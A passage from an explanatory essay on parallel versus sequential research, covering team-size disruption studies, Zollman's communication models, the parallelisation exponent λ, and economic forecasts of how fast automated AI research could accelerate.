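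In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that the critics' five-year citation window was too short because small teams' papers take longer to attract attention. They reproduced the critics' positive relationship between team size and disruption with a five-year window, but the relationship was negative again with windows of ten years or more, even after they controlled for the length of the reference list. They also pointed out that the 2019 study had already compared papers by the same author and papers from the same period.

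The latest challenge comes from Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit, so the choice of window can't be the whole explanation. But random deletion may overcorrect, because a single author's ten references may be the ten that mattered most, while ten picked at random from forty may omit the one that later papers keep citing.

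Huang and Xie also devised an index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. It separated Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers far better than D. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

The new index may partly measure popularity, though. Suppose 30% of the papers that cite a given paper also cite one of its references, and 100 other papers cite only the reference. If the paper has ten citations, its score against that reference is 0.036. If it has 1,000 citations, its score is 0.36, even though the same share of the papers citing it also cite the reference. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and papers by larger teams tend to have more than papers by smaller teams. Huang and Xie show that the length of the reference list can't explain how well their index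 identifies breakthroughs, but citation counts seem a likelier explanation.

The evidence no longer supports a confident claim that small teams are more disruptive, and the opposite claim depends on a new measure. Team size is also a poor proxy for independent parallel work or long work, because members of a large team share their results and a single author may spend two months or ten years on a paper.

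### When less communication helps

Philosophers have used models of scientific communities to study whether separate efforts help. In papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman imagined researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be slightly better. Each researcher uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. If the new treatment is better but everyone comes to prefer the old one, nobody tests the new one again and the mistake becomes permanent.

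In Zollman's simulations, communities reached agreement faster when everybody saw all the results, but they were more likely to agree on the better treatment when researchers heard only from a few neighbours. To see why, suppose a first study has a 30% chance of making a good treatment look bad. If ten groups all trust that study, there is a 30% chance that they all give up on the treatment. If each group runs its own study before hearing from the others, that chance falls to about six in a million.

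Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the American doctor Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach, probably because the stain he used didn't show them. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Less communication doesn't always help. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the benefit appeared only in a small part of the model's range, mainly when the two treatments were hard to tell apart and there were few researchers or little data. In a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, groups of people searched for the highest point on a hidden landscape, and well-connected groups did better. The model is also about abandoning a good option too early, not about problems in which each step needs the last. In those problems, withholding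 a result makes others repeat the work.

People can get much of the benefit by separating efforts at the start and connecting them later, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes groups. Military planners reached a related conclusion decades ago. The research organisation RAND found that running competing projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) built on that finding with a model of when to run such projects. Nelson thought the case for them was clearest when planners wanted a large technical advance.

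### The parallelisation penalty

Economists describe the limits of parallel research with a single number. In the standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, the level of technology A improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and AI forecasters often call it the parallelisation penalty.

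| λ | Effect of twice as many researchers | Effect of 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% faster | 6 times faster |
| 0.5 | 41% faster | 100 times faster |
| 0.75 | 68% faster | 1,000 times faster |
| 1 | twice as fast | 10,000 times faster |

These figures apply to a sudden increase, before the extra progress makes further ideas harder to find. Statistical estimates of λ vary widely and average only about 0.2. The studies that report them show some signs of publication bias. Forecasters of AI progress usually assume a value between 0.4 and 0.7.

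λ is hard to estimate mainly because the number of researchers has grown gradually while ideas were becoming harder to find. Suppose the number grows by 4% a year and technology improves at a steady 2%. In the formula, progress stays steady only if 4λ equals 2β. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1 fits this history, and so does a λ of 0.75 with a β of 1.5. But if 10,000 times as many researchers arrived at once, progress would be 100 times faster under the first pair of values and 1,000 times faster under the second. Economists can't tell from the historical record which pair is right, and nobody has seen a field grow 10,000-fold at once.

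Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same point about AI research, where the data identify λ only in combination with the other exponents. In the standard model, whether automated AI research keeps accelerating depends on this combination, which people can estimate, but the speed of any acceleration also depends on λ itself.

### How forecasters apply the penalty to AI

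Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6, and acknowledges in a footnote not knowing of any good evidence for this value. Its model applies the penalty for parallel work to extra researchers but not to extra speed, because a faster researcher can still use each result in the next step. If an AI company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times faster, the penalty applies only to the increase in number.

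Computing power for experiments also limits progress in the model, so thinking and computing each count for half. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster (30 to the power 0.3), while having researchers who think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster (30 to the power 0.5). Together they make it about 15 times faster. A 30-fold increase in depth therefore makes progress about twice as fast as the same increase in breadth, but this follows from the assumed λ and isn't evidence that depth matters more.

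Forecasters disagree about whether AI researchers would face a larger or smaller penalty for working in parallel than people do. When a human field expands, it may have to hire less able researchers, whereas the millionth copy of a model is as good as the first. New copies can also start with the same information and share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model have similar biases. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

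Trammell's main objection is to treating λ as constant, because the formula then implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. However many of today's engineers join the project, they still have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

The invented ten-step problem from the start shows how λ changes. Each step takes at least an hour, a lone worker needs about 20, and workers share every correct step.

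| Workers | Average time for ten steps | Speed-up | λ that would give this speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours | none | – |
| 10 | 25 hours | 8 times | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 hours | 20 times | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 20 times | 0.33 |

Someone who measured λ with ten workers and applied it to 10,000 would predict a speed-up of about 4,000 times instead of 20. Forecasts of automated AI research may involve a similar extrapolation, from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones.

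Trammell argues that the ceiling can rise, because better simulators, faster chips and software for coordinating agents let more researchers work usefully at once. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, AI progress may accelerate less sharply, or it may speed up and then stop accelerating. He believes such tools improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers limited progress more often than the ceiling did, which would help explain why economists left the ceiling out.

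Tadepalli has a different objection. The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, and extra copies of an AI system help only with the tasks it can do, just as more attempts don't help with problems on which p is zero. The tasks it can't do then hold up the rest. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems quickly become able to do more of the tasks and cheaper to run. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

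In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also let the exponents change over time. They measure AI ability with an index and estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, but think it has been rising.

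None of these models is based on a direct measurement of how progress changes when the number of researchers suddenly rises. AI agents make such an experiment possible for the first time, because a company can start 10 or 10,000 identical researchers at once. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. The shared-forum experiments described earlier were a small step in this direction. Their largest teams did worse than somewhat smaller ones, so they may already have passed that point.
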